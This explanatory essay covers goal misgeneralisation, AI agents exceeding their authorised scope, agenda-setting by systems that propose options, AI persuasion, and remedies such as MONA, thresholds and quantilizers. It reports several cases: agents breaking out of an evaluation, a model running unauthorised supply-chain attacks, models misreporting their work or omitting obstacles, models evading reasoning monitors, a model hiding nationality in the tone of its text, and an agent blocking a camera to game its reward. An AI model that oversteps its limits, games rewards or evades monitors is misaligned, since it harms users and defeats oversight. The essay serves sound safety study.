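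In CoinRun, the agent went for the coin far more reliably when just 2% of its training levels had randomly placed coins. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that training with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. More variety was needed in mazes, where Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese near the upper right corner. It kept using the corner as a guide until the area where the cheese could appear was quite large.

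These remedies require someone to know which feature to vary. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a way to find useful training levels automatically, by favouring those with high regret, the gap between the best achievable reward and the reward the agent earns. In CoinRun, an agent that always runs right has little regret when the coin is at the end of the level, but a regret of up to 10 when the coin is off its path. Training would therefore concentrate on levels where "get the coin" and "go right" require different actions. The method still needs a source that sometimes produces such levels.

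### Does this apply to language models?

The CoinRun agent never received an instruction. Its designers wanted it to get the coin, but it had only pixels and rewards to learn from. Developers train language models on a huge variety of requests, and a model that ignored what people asked for would score badly on most of them. The model therefore has to use the instruction to score well, much as the CoinRun agent had to look for the coin to earn rewards reliably when coins were placed at random. CoinRun shows that a correct reward does not guarantee the intended goal, but we can't infer from it how often a modern agent will fail.

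Varied training helps a system learn one goal rather than another only if the two require different actions somewhere in training. "Finish the task" and "finish the task within the limits the user set" require the same actions unless the limits get in the way. If the limits rarely get in the way during training, or if the scoring rule doesn't detect violations, the system may learn to respect limits much less reliably than it learns to finish tasks.

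Language models can misgeneralise even simple behaviour such as asking questions. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts an experiment from Shah and colleagues in which the language model Gopher evaluated arithmetic expressions and could ask for the values of unknown variables. Gopher still asked redundant questions when an expression had no unknowns. It had apparently learned to ask at least one question rather than to ask when it lacked information. An agent may therefore pause often without needing a human decision.

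*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of how language-model agents fail, warns that training on human feedback may reward appearing correct instead of succeeding. It adds that even a small difference between the intended and learned objectives can affect many actions in a long task before anyone notices. For example, if the difference gave each step an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a wrong action, a 600-step storage job would have about a 45% chance (1 − 0.999^600) of containing at least one.

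Developers can use process reward models to score intermediate steps as well as results. According to the survey, the evidence for these models comes mainly from mathematical reasoning, where a checker can judge each step separately. That evidence doesn't show that they can detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task. For example, an agent deleting files from a shared drive might pursue a goal the team never wanted, even though each deletion looks reasonable.

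### Keeping to an authorised scope

Recent tests of whether agents stay within their authorised scope give mixed results. In its system card (safety report) for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that the model tends more than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks.

OpenAI reported much better results for its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and into the systems of the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company built a new test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it exceeds its intended scope. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra did so 0% of the time. OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office environments,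 such as making unauthorised transactions or losing data.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, reported a less reassuring result on 28 September 2026. In simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it depends on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the rates, which appear here next to OpenAI's own.

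| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorised target | not given | 48% | 0% |
| AISI's simulation, from Help Net Security: completed an out-of-scope attack | 0% | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The two tests use different tasks and count different things, so percentages cannot be compared across rows. But the order of Sol and Astra reverses between the rows. A model's record on one test of scope is evidently a poor guide to its record on another, even when both tests draw on earlier incidents.

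AISI's figure is not an estimate of how often Astra would do this for an ordinary customer. The institute tested a pre-release version and switched off the cyber classifiers, which are filters designed to block such activity. The test ran in a simulation and affected no live systems. AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation, since the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs that its surroundings were artificial. This could have raised the rate if the model acted more freely against targets it took to be fake, or lowered it if the model acted more carefully because it suspected a test.

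Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. No human was there to decide, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even in some cases where it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The reply was ambiguous enough that the model is not solely to blame. AISI also tried clearer instructions that explicitly limited the scope to a list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. Ambiguous wording is a less convincing explanation for those cases.

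Unclear instructions may have contributed more to an earlier incident, during an AISI exercise that tested seven models over 122 runs. The prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems that were out of scope. But according to OpenAI, it did not explain how the agents could use the open internet, which AISI considers a possible contributing cause. The problem is not confined to one developer, since a later AISI post examined why Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack.

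On the day AISI published its results for Astra, OpenAI said it had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the company's own testing found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests, GPT-6.1 did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to exceed its authorised scope without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and reporting to the user.

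Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same model had become better at avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying in scope. One would expect this if training rewarded models for overcoming obstacles without teaching them well enough which obstacles are limits. A missing file and a refused permission can both keep an agent from finishing its task, but only the refusal reflects a human decision. OpenAI has not confirmed this explanation, and planned to investigate the cause of the regression.

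Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 in place of the model it had shelved. According to its system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. The shelving shows that internal tests can catch a regression before release, and that a more capable successor can be worse at staying within limits.

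### What counts as evidence

When people say that a system has the goal they gave it, they may mean that it usually does what they ask, that it also does so in unfamiliar situations, or that it has no other aim. These claims need different evidence.

Ordinary testing can show that a system usually does what people ask. If it completes *n* independent test jobs without a failure, its true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. After 300 jobs without a failure, the rate could still be 1%.

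The optimists have good evidence for this claim. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new model follows users' templates more closely. It also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra more than doubled the pass rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a set of legal assignments, where the work must meet every requirement of a detailed brief. These are OpenAI's figures for its own product, but they suggest progress on a weakness that Yang and colleagues found in older models, which did worse as the number of stated requirements grew.

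Clean test runs are much weaker evidence about unfamiliar situations, since the 3/*n* bound holds only for jobs like those in the test. The CoinRun agent could have passed a million tests with the coin on the right. No number of successes can prove that a system keeps its goal everywhere, though one failure in a well-chosen situation can refute it. The claim gains support as testers vary more of the features that might matter, but they have to think of those features first. AISI based its simulation on what it knew from earlier incidents, and Help Net Security quotes AISI as saying that spotting novel failures "remains an urgent and open technical question".

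Good behaviour is even weaker evidence that a system has no other aim. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with misaligned objectives may appear helpful because helpful behaviour serves those objectives too. If a system would behave the same way in a test whether or not its objectives were misaligned, then by Bayes' rule the test leaves the odds of misalignment unchanged. This matters more when a model can recognise tests. The news outlet Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra was remarkably aware of being evaluated, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness, according to the system card that Mowshowitz quotes.

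Overreach doesn't prove that a system has a different goal from the one it was given. In AISI's simulation, Astra may have been pursuing the objective that the testers had set, by means they had ruled out. Similarly, an agent that deletes a colleague's backup to lower the storage bill has the right goal but doesn't observe the right limits. The colleague loses the backup whether or not the agent has a hidden aim, but the remedy depends on which is the case. Better training on limits might correct the deletion, whereas a hidden aim could survive such training and affect the agent's behavior in other situations.

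Researchers can look for other aims more directly by reading the reasoning that many models write out before they act, but this record is not fully reliable. OpenAI says its results for Astra underscore the need for auditing methods that go beyond reading this reasoning. Mowshowitz quotes the finding that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitors of its written reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra does.

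Interpretability research examines the computations inside a network. Langosco and colleagues did this on a small scale. They compared the critic's values with and without a coin, and found a wrong goal that differed from the one visible in the agent's behaviour. For language-model agents, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation* combines tests of behaviour with evidence from internal representations, and calls this a first step. If researchers found a representation of the stated purpose inside a model, and could change the model's behaviour by altering that representation, they would have good evidence that the instruction works as a goal. Ruling out every other aim would require a nearly complete account of what the network computes, which nobody has for a large language model.

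## Who draws up the options that people choose from?

Nobody can yet rule out hidden aims in a large language model. One possible precaution is to let the model only propose plans, with nothing happening until people choose one. A hidden aim then can't change the shared drive directly, but it can still affect which plans people see.

### A sound choice from a slanted list

In political science, agenda-setting means deciding which options come to a vote. Any system that prepares a list of options has this power. Suppose the storage agent has found five ways to cut the bill. Each plan has some value to the team, and each would have earned the agent some reward in training, which happened to favour quick and visible savings.

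| Plan | Value to the team | Reward in the agent's training |
|---|---|---|
| A. Ask each project's owner what can go | 9 | 1 |
| B. Delete exact duplicates after checking links | 8 | 2 |
| C. Archive everything older than three years | 5 | 8 |
| D. Compress all finished projects | 4 | 7 |
| E. Delete everything unopened for a year | 2 | 9 |

The agent must show three plans, and it shows C, D and E. The team correctly judges C to be the best of the three and picks it. It gets a plan worth 5 instead of 9, even though it made every choice itself. The agent could not have got the team to choose E from any list of three, because the team likes every other plan better.

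Little of this loss comes from showing only three plans. There are ten ways to choose three plans out of five. Plan A is the best plan on six of those lists, B on three, and C on one. An agent that picked three plans at random would therefore give the team an average of 0.6 × 9 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × 5 = 8.3 points.

Every description on the slanted list may be true, so the team could check each one and find nothing wrong. If training rewarded fast savings, the agent might also list the fast plans out of habit, much as the CoinRun agent ran to the right, without having a secret agenda.

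### Designs in which the system proposes

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) envisions a large collection of AI services instead of one powerful agent. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines such a service as a system that delivers a bounded result for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. An agent with an open-ended goal has no such limits. In a talk at the EA Global conference (2018), Drexler similarly described existing AI as systems that do roughly what someone wants within a limited time and budget.

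Drexler's main example is engineering design. A person describes what they want in conversation, and the system turns the description first into an informal concept and then into a technical specification. Its core generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the objectives and constraints. Designs that pass screening and comparison with competitors may then go into use. No component has the task of improving itself or optimising the state of the world. Drexler expects developers' pursuit of efficiency to remove components that do anything beyond their task, because the extra activity uses resources. But slanting a list of options takes no extra resources, so the pursuit of efficiency alone would not remove it.

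Drexler also distinguishes good advice from advice designed to win acceptance. Developers can score an option by how well things would go if people chose it. If they instead score a message by how well things go after people read it, they reward the system for swaying its readers. Drexler prefers systems that list options with their projected costs, benefits and risks. Because these may not be comparable on one scale, he suggests Pareto criteria, which discard an option only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. He later developed this division of labour into an "open agency" model, in which separate systems generate rival plans, criticise them and carry out bounded parts of the plan that people choose.

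Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, applies human judgment to single actions instead of whole plans. In an essay on the website Arbital, he describes an approval-directed agent, which takes the action its user would most approve of. He groups it with agents that do what the user would tell them to do and agents that learn what the user would prefer them to do. He calls all three act-based because they work from people's short-term preferences about actions.

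Christiano argues that such agents can tolerate errors. Even a very crude model of people predicts that they don't approve of being killed or manipulated. An agent with a roughly correct model would also ask its user what to do, and the answers would improve the model. However, the agent has only as much foresight as its user. Christiano thinks people can keep up if they use AI tools themselves and delegate some judgments to others they trust. He would accept a person needing a few days to evaluate a decision that an AI made in seconds.

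Christiano reports an objection from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that a model of human approval might learn a false general rule, such as that people approve of whatever maximises some quantity, and act on it with disastrous results. Christiano replies that this would be a comically bad prediction of what people approve of, and that the issue is how hard it would be for a system to notice the error. Ryan Carey's comment on the essay is harder to answer. Carey accepts that slightly wrong actions may be harmless if they resemble what people normally do, but he expects a system that searches for the highest-scoring action to find strange exceptions.

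A simple calculation supports Carey. Suppose all the actions deserve the same approval, and the agent's predictions of that approval have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the agent overrates the best-looking of ten actions by about 1.5 points, and the best-looking of a million by about 4.9. A wider search makes the agent's top-rated action less trustworthy, unless the agent checks that action with a real person.

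*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, sets out a research plan for a "Scientist AI" whose core system is not an agent. Its world model generates theories that explain the data, and its inference machine uses them to answer questions with probabilities. Developers would train it to explain events rather than to please people or achieve results. Its predictions could still influence what they predict, as an election forecast may change votes, so the plan allows the system to answer as though it did not exist or had no effect on the rest of the world.

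A Scientist AI could also serve as a guardrail for ordinary agents, by estimating the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocking the action if that probability is too high. The threshold must be set carefully, because risks too small to block can still add up over a 600-step job. A guardrail might block plan E on the shared drive, but it would not add plan A to the list.

These designs would place the human decision at different points of the storage job:

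| Design | What enters | Who decides | What then runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded services | The team's request and limits on time and cost | The team, choosing among scored plans | The chosen plan, as a set of bounded tasks |
| Approval-directed agent | The state of the drive and a model of what the team approves of | The model, which may predict that the team wants to be asked | One action, after which the agent decides again |
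| Scientist AI as adviser | Data about the drive and a question, such as whether anyone will miss a folder | The team, given a probability | Nothing until a person acts |
| Scientist AI as guardrail | An action that another agent proposes | A risk threshold that people set in advance | The action, if its estimated risk is low enough |

### Training without a reward for steering

Reinforcement learning usually credits an action with later rewards, so a system that draws up options can learn to slant them if doing so leads to higher rewards after people choose. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", that removes this incentive.

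They target reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. In multi-step reward hacking, the system needs at least two steps to get the high reward, so an overseer who examines each step separately may see nothing wrong.

Ordinary training chooses the action at step *i* to maximise

*r*ᵢ + γ*r*ᵢ₊₁ + γ²*r*ᵢ₊₂ + …,

where *r* is the reward at each step and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. MONA maximises only

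*r*ᵢ + *A*ᵢ,

where *A*ᵢ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The optimisation looks one step ahead, and the long-term judgment comes from the overseer. The overseer must give this approval by predicting what an action will do, without observing what it actually led to.

In the first experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. This score counted for one tenth as much as the score for passing the tests. Suppose weak and thorough tests are equally correct and both earn 0.1, but the model's code passes all the weak tests and only 60% of the thorough ones. Ordinary training adds the two scores, giving 1.1 for weak tests and 0.7 for thorough ones, so it favours weak tests. MONA rewards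 the test-writing step only with the 0.1 that both kinds earn, so it gives the model no incentive to write weak tests.

The real results followed this pattern in ten training runs per method. The ordinarily trained model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which earned it high rewards, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA model earned less reward in training and wrote better code. The researchers had told the model in its prompt that it was a "bad programmer", because it was already too good at such problems for training to improve it. They believe the prompt subtly changed what it explored, so the size of the effect may not carry over to normal use.

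The second experiment comes closer to agenda-setting, because one step controls what information the next step receives. The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that cash flow predicted the correct answer 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time.

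The ordinarily trained model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, although the monitor almost never penalised it. It had learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. In one example, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers switched the nationalities in the applications, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and the switch did not affect its performance.

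The monitor did not cause the model to hide nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary model still hid nationality in the tone. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

The third experiment used a small grid world in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in. An agent trained to look far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both boxes in for double the reward. An agent with a one-step horizon did not learn to do this. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons let the agent perform well without learning to block the camera.

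MONA fails if approval depends on results. In a variation of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model made the loan decision. The trained model soon learned to influence that copy through the tone of its summaries. The same problem would probably arise if an overseer approved lists of options based on which option people later chose.

MONA also doesn't prevent reward hacking in a single step, such as hard-coding the answers that tests expect. It removes only the incentive that training gives for multi-step tricks, so a model might still carry out one it learned elsewhere. And at each step, the model still gains by making its current action look good to the overseer.

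Performance can also suffer, because a model trained with MONA can't learn a good strategy whose value the overseer doesn't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which baffled experts at first but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would have had great difficulty finding it. They also prove that, with perfect optimisation and approval based on an expert's expected future rewards, MONA does at least as well as the expert. They do not recommend MONA for today's systems, for which they consider monitoring and correction sufficient. MONA is more attractive for a system that prepares lists of options for people, since a plan that nobody can recognise as good would be of little use on such a list.

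### How much of the goal comes from the system?

Language models give most of their users passing suggestions rather than a formal list of plans, and some of these suggestions become part of the goal. Kim, Mindel and colleagues measured this in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026), using 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. They divided each goal into a desired outcome, such as a day's itinerary in New York, and requirements, such as a rest stop after lunch. An automated judge then traced who introduced each requirement and which earlier remarks had influenced it.

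By this measure, models contributed only 11–26% of goal-shaping overall, and people usually set the direction. But models made many of the smaller choices, creating 33% of the individual requirements in writing, 38% in planning and 47% in data analysis.

When a person states a requirement, the model's influence on it can be hard to see. Kim and colleagues examined 30 requirements that users had created under some influence from the model. In 60% of these cases, the user had reacted to a draft or other material that the model supplied. A draft narrows attention much as a short list does, because people are more likely to correct what they are shown than to ask for a different approach.

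In simulations where language models played both user and assistant, the assistant's share of the requirements rose from 31% under normal conditions to 70% when the simulated user could leave its wishes underspecified. Assistants fully implemented 35.3% of the requirements they created in the same turn that introduced them, before the user could respond. The number of requirements had almost no correlation with the quality of the result (−0.002).

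A model that acts without explaining its choices may decide just as much as one that explains them, while leaving fewer requirements on record for people to object to. This could explain why models seem to contribute less in logs from more autonomous agents, where they created only 5–18% of the requirements, much less than in chat. Another simulation suggests the same explanation. Agents contributed 42.9% of the requirements when they had to send a message before using any tool, compared with 24.5% when they could act silently.

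Kim and colleagues also asked ten people to plan trips with a model and then showed them an analysis of who had contributed what. Nine said it made them notice something new. One agreed with the final plan but remarked, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". On a five-point scale, participants lowered their ratings of their own part in carrying out the work by an average of 1.8 points. Their ratings of the model's part in shaping the goal changed by an average of 1.6 points, but some rose and others fell, so the average rating fell by 0.4. The study had few participants, and the scores they saw on the screen may have anchored their answers, so it is stronger evidence that people misjudge their own part than of whether they overestimate or underestimate it.

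### When the proposer argues its case

A system that draws up a list of plans can also argue for one of them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI persuades people in four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The researchers came mainly from the University of Oxford and AISI. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

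| Human persuaders | Shift in attitude compared with control | Further shift when AI argued |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours on average. Later, 43 of them returned after further coaching, which included practicing against the AI and seeing what it would have said in their place. They were still 4.1 points behind.

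In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A team could impose the same limit on proposals. But the limited AI was still as persuasive as a coached elite debater, so an office agent under that limit might still be very persuasive when describing its own plan.

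The number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt their partner had lied or made things up. People who can't tell true claims from false ones in a policy debate may not do much better with a technical plan.

Most of the effect on attitudes had disappeared by a follow-up survey a median of ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. No effect on donations was detectable after about four and a half months. This fading matters for politics, but it would not help a team that approved a deletion right after reading the argument for it.

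The study measures how persuasive AI can be when told to persuade, and doesn't show that an agent would push for its own plan without such an instruction. The participants were also discussing politics with strangers, whereas a team that knows its own drive has better grounds to resist. Still, the results suggest that a person's agreement after a long, fluent explanation is weak evidence that the plan is good.

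### Rivals, refusals and independent checks

A team can ask for a longer list. If the storage agent had to show four of its five plans, the list would include A or B, and the team would get at least 8 points. But this works only if the set of plans is fixed, because an agent that also invents the plans can fill a longer list with bad ones.

Letting the team reject every plan helps if the team has a good alternative. Suppose the team could sort the largest folders by hand, which is worth 6 points. It would then refuse plan C. If the agent earns nothing when the team refuses, the agent does best by including plan B, which the team would choose because it is worth 8 points. If sorting by hand is worth only 3 points, the team still accepts C and the right to refuse changes nothing. The right also helps little if people seldom use it.

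Rival proposers can supply options that one agent's list leaves out. Even a second agent that picked three plans at random would raise the team's average result from 5 points to 8.3. An identical copy of the first agent would show the same three plans and add nothing. The same training could give the copies the same slant, even if they did not collude.

Drexler argues that deceptive collusion between AI systems would require peculiar and fragile conditions. An inconclusive experiment by Farquhar and colleagues offers slight support. Two agents bidding against each other in auctions tried several ways to coordinate, including hiding their price limits in their bids, but never reached lasting cooperation. The researchers attribute this to their training set-up, so the result is weak evidence about better-trained agents.

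Rewarding proposers when their plan is chosen gives them reason to offer good plans, but also to make their plans sound better than they are. Drexler acknowledges that competition may favour appealing messages over sound ones. Hackenburg and colleagues add that even when both sides have equally capable AI, the company that supplies it could favour one side by deciding which positions its models will argue for. Using proposers from different developers, trained in different ways, would reduce this risk but not remove it.

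Independent evaluation addresses false or flattering descriptions. It would have made no difference in the five-plan example, because the team had already valued correctly the three plans it saw. To find omissions, an evaluator must search for plans of its own, which makes it a rival proposer. An evaluator also needs evidence that the proposer didn't supply. In the loan experiment, the monitor read everything the model wrote and still missed the signal in the model's tone. The researchers found it by changing the nationality in the original application and watching the decision change. An evaluator of the storage plans would likewise need its own access to the drive.

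The remedies therefore work better together. A team might get lists from two unrelated systems, have a third check the claims against the drive, and keep a workable alternative in case the team rejects every option. This is close to Drexler's open agency. It costs more than asking one agent, so teams might avoid it when competitors let their agents act alone.

### Would systems that act win anyway?

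Critics of advisory designs expect firms that wait for people to choose to lose to firms whose AI decides and acts at once, so that even cautious firms eventually stop asking. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that the leading companies are concentrating on generalist agents. The guardrail it proposes is partly a response to this, since it would let companies keep their agents and add a separate check.

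Drexler accepts the objection for fast, tactical decisions such as missile guidance and financial trading, where a delay can lose the contest. He rejects it for strategic decisions, which are less urgent and have higher stakes. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so people can benefit from its ability without giving up the choice. A strategy that people approve slowly can still include fast responses. His example is American nuclear strategy, which planners have revised over decades but which allows an immediate counterstrike.

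Office work lies between these cases, and the time spent asking people depends mainly on how much each choice covers. If each choice takes two minutes, approving all 600 actions of the storage job takes 20 hours, while choosing a plan and making three later decisions takes eight minutes. Few competitors would gain much by saving those eight minutes. The objection is stronger for owners who want no involvement at all, such as those who want an agent to find ways of making money and pursue them indefinitely. A bounded service offers them less because someone has to keep setting its tasks.

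Drexler also expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority, because handing over increasingly important decisions brings growing risks and shrinking benefits. That seems plausible for the final decision. But he suggests that a leader under time pressure could scan a menu of presumably excellent options and quickly choose one by instinct. That leader would have no time to look for missing options, so the outcome would depend largely on the person or AI system that prepared the menu.

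## How does a system know when it has finished?

After a team picks a plan from a menu, it might not make another choice until the agent reports that the job is done. Until then, the completion criterion determines how far the agent goes. If the criterion is loose, the agent may stop halfway.

### Why one more check always helps

A goal can have a clear end point and still give an agent no reason to stop. Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, illustrates this with the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom carries on after the cauldron is full. Soares imagines the broom running a program that scores outcomes by whether the cauldron is full. Extra water can't raise that score, but the program chooses actions by their expected score, so it favors actions that make a full cauldron more likely. Even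 if it put the probability that the cauldron is full at 99.9%, it would still use any spare resources to raise that figure, such as by fetching more water in case the cauldron leaks.

Some arithmetic shows why this never ends. Suppose each check of the work cuts the remaining doubt to a tenth, so that *n* checks leave a doubt of 10^−*n*. The next check then raises the probability of success by

10^−*n* − 10^−(*n*+1) = 9 × 10^−(*n*+1).

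After ten checks, another check adds very little to the probability of success, but the gain is never zero, so an agent that maximises only that probability always checks again.

A small penalty for each check changes the result. If success is worth 1 and each check subtracts 0.001, the first three checks add 0.9, 0.09 and 0.009. The fourth would add only 0.0009, less than the penalty, so the agent stops after three. Even if the penalty is a thousand times smaller, it stops after six. But this depends on doubt falling quickly. If *n* checks leave a doubt of 1/(*n* + 1), the agent stops after 31 checks with the larger penalty and 999 with the smaller one.

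The penalty for extra work also has to include any damage that work might do. Suppose the task is complete when the team's storage bill is below $400, and the agent's forecast of the bill has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of $5. A forecast of $395 gives an 84% chance that the bill is below $400. Deleting more files raises the chance to 98% at a forecast of $390 and 99.9% at $385. An agent that maximises this chance keeps deleting until no files are left. If the penalty covers only the agent's computing time, it is close to zero for each deletion, whatever the file was worth to the team.

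Today's language-model agents don't usually calculate such probabilities before they act. They stop when the model writes a closing message instead of another command. The termination probability β is therefore learned in training, and it can be too high or too low. Soares's argument describes current agents poorly, since they sometimes give up too early. It is more useful as a warning about training that rewards completion without penalizing extra effort.

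### Thresholds and budgets

Soares wants the broom to "not try too hard", and researchers have proposed several ways to make that precise. In the simplest, the agent accepts any plan whose probability of success is at least a threshold τ, and gains nothing from a higher probability. With τ = 0.99, the agent in the first example stops after two checks.

A threshold removes the agent's reason to keep going, but it doesn't distinguish between the plans that meet it. Deleting the whole drive would also bring the bill below $400 with a probability above 0.99. *New paper* (2015), a research summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that an agent seeking a good enough plan might build a second agent that maximises, since maximising is a very effective way to meet a threshold. A more ordinary problem is that the probability is the agent's own estimate. If the agent is right only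 80% of the time when it claims 99%, it leaves one in five of those jobs unfinished.

A budget limits the work instead of the certainty. The agent maximises its chance of success subject to

total cost ≤ *B*,

where the cost may be steps, money or hours. Budgets have a practical advantage, because ordinary software outside the agent can count steps and cut the agent off. But they limit how much an agent does without limiting what each step can do. A script that deletes 4,000 files fits within a budget of one command. A budget may also run out at a bad moment, such as when the agent has removed some recordings and not yet verified their copies. And a maximising agent that finishes early still has a reason to spend what remains.

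### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer in 2016 as a compromise between imitating people and maximising a score. It needs a trusted distribution *D* over actions, such as how often human administrators choose each way of cleaning up a drive. It ranks these actions by expected score, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one of them at random in proportion to *D*. With *q* = 1 it imitates people, and as *q* approaches 0 it approaches a maximiser limited to actions people sometimes take.

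As Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, explains, a quantilizer chooses no action more than 1/*q* times as often as *D* does. If *Q*(*a*) is the probability that it picks action *a*, then

*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*.

Let *c*(*a*) be the cost of an action in ways that the score leaves out, and suppose it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

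expected cost under *Q* ≤ (1/*q*) × expected cost under *D*.

This holds even if nobody knows what *c* is, which is the method's main attraction. Suppose one human clean-up plan in 1,000 wipes out irreplaceable records, a loss of $10,000, and the others do no harm, so the average loss is $10. If the destructive plan also saves the most storage, a maximiser picks it every time and loses $10,000. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 picks it with probability 0.001/0.1, or 1%, so its expected loss is $100. With *q* = 0.01, the expected loss rises to $1,000.

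When a quantilizer stops also depends on how people behave. Hardly anyone checks a cauldron a thousand times, so plans with endless checks have little probability under *D*. MIRI similarly argues that a quantilizer would rarely hand the work to a maximiser if doing so is very unlikely under *D*.

The guarantee is relative to *D*, though, so if administrators often empty the recycle bin without looking, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 may do so up to ten times as often. Taylor also identified a weakness with repeated decisions. Suppose some harm requires three steps in a row, each of which people take independently one time in ten, so that they cause the harm once in 1,000 jobs. An agent that quantilizes each step separately with *q* = 0.1 could take all three steps every time. If it quantilized whole plans with the same *q* instead, the harm would occur in at most 1% of jobs. But in a 600-step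 storage job, an agent that chooses a whole plan at the start has little room to react to what it finds.

Carey shows that the guarantee also needs a limit on how much the score can underrate an action. Perhaps human clean-ups go well mainly because people phone the owners first, but phone calls don't raise the score. The top tenth of plans might then not include any phone calls. If the score can underrate actions without limit, either plain imitation or plain maximisation offers a better guarantee than quantilizing.

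Carey tried the method on three simulated tasks with faulty scores. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward but was scored on leaning forward, and an agent trained on that score leaned over and fell. In another, a car had to climb out of a valley but was scored only on how far right it was. In the third, a pinball game, an agent could trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely. Quantilizers did better than maximisers on the real objective in all three tasks. Compared with imitating the human players, however, a quantilizer was clearly better only in the hopping task, with *q* = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, one of the two tasks where the quantilizer did worse than imitation.

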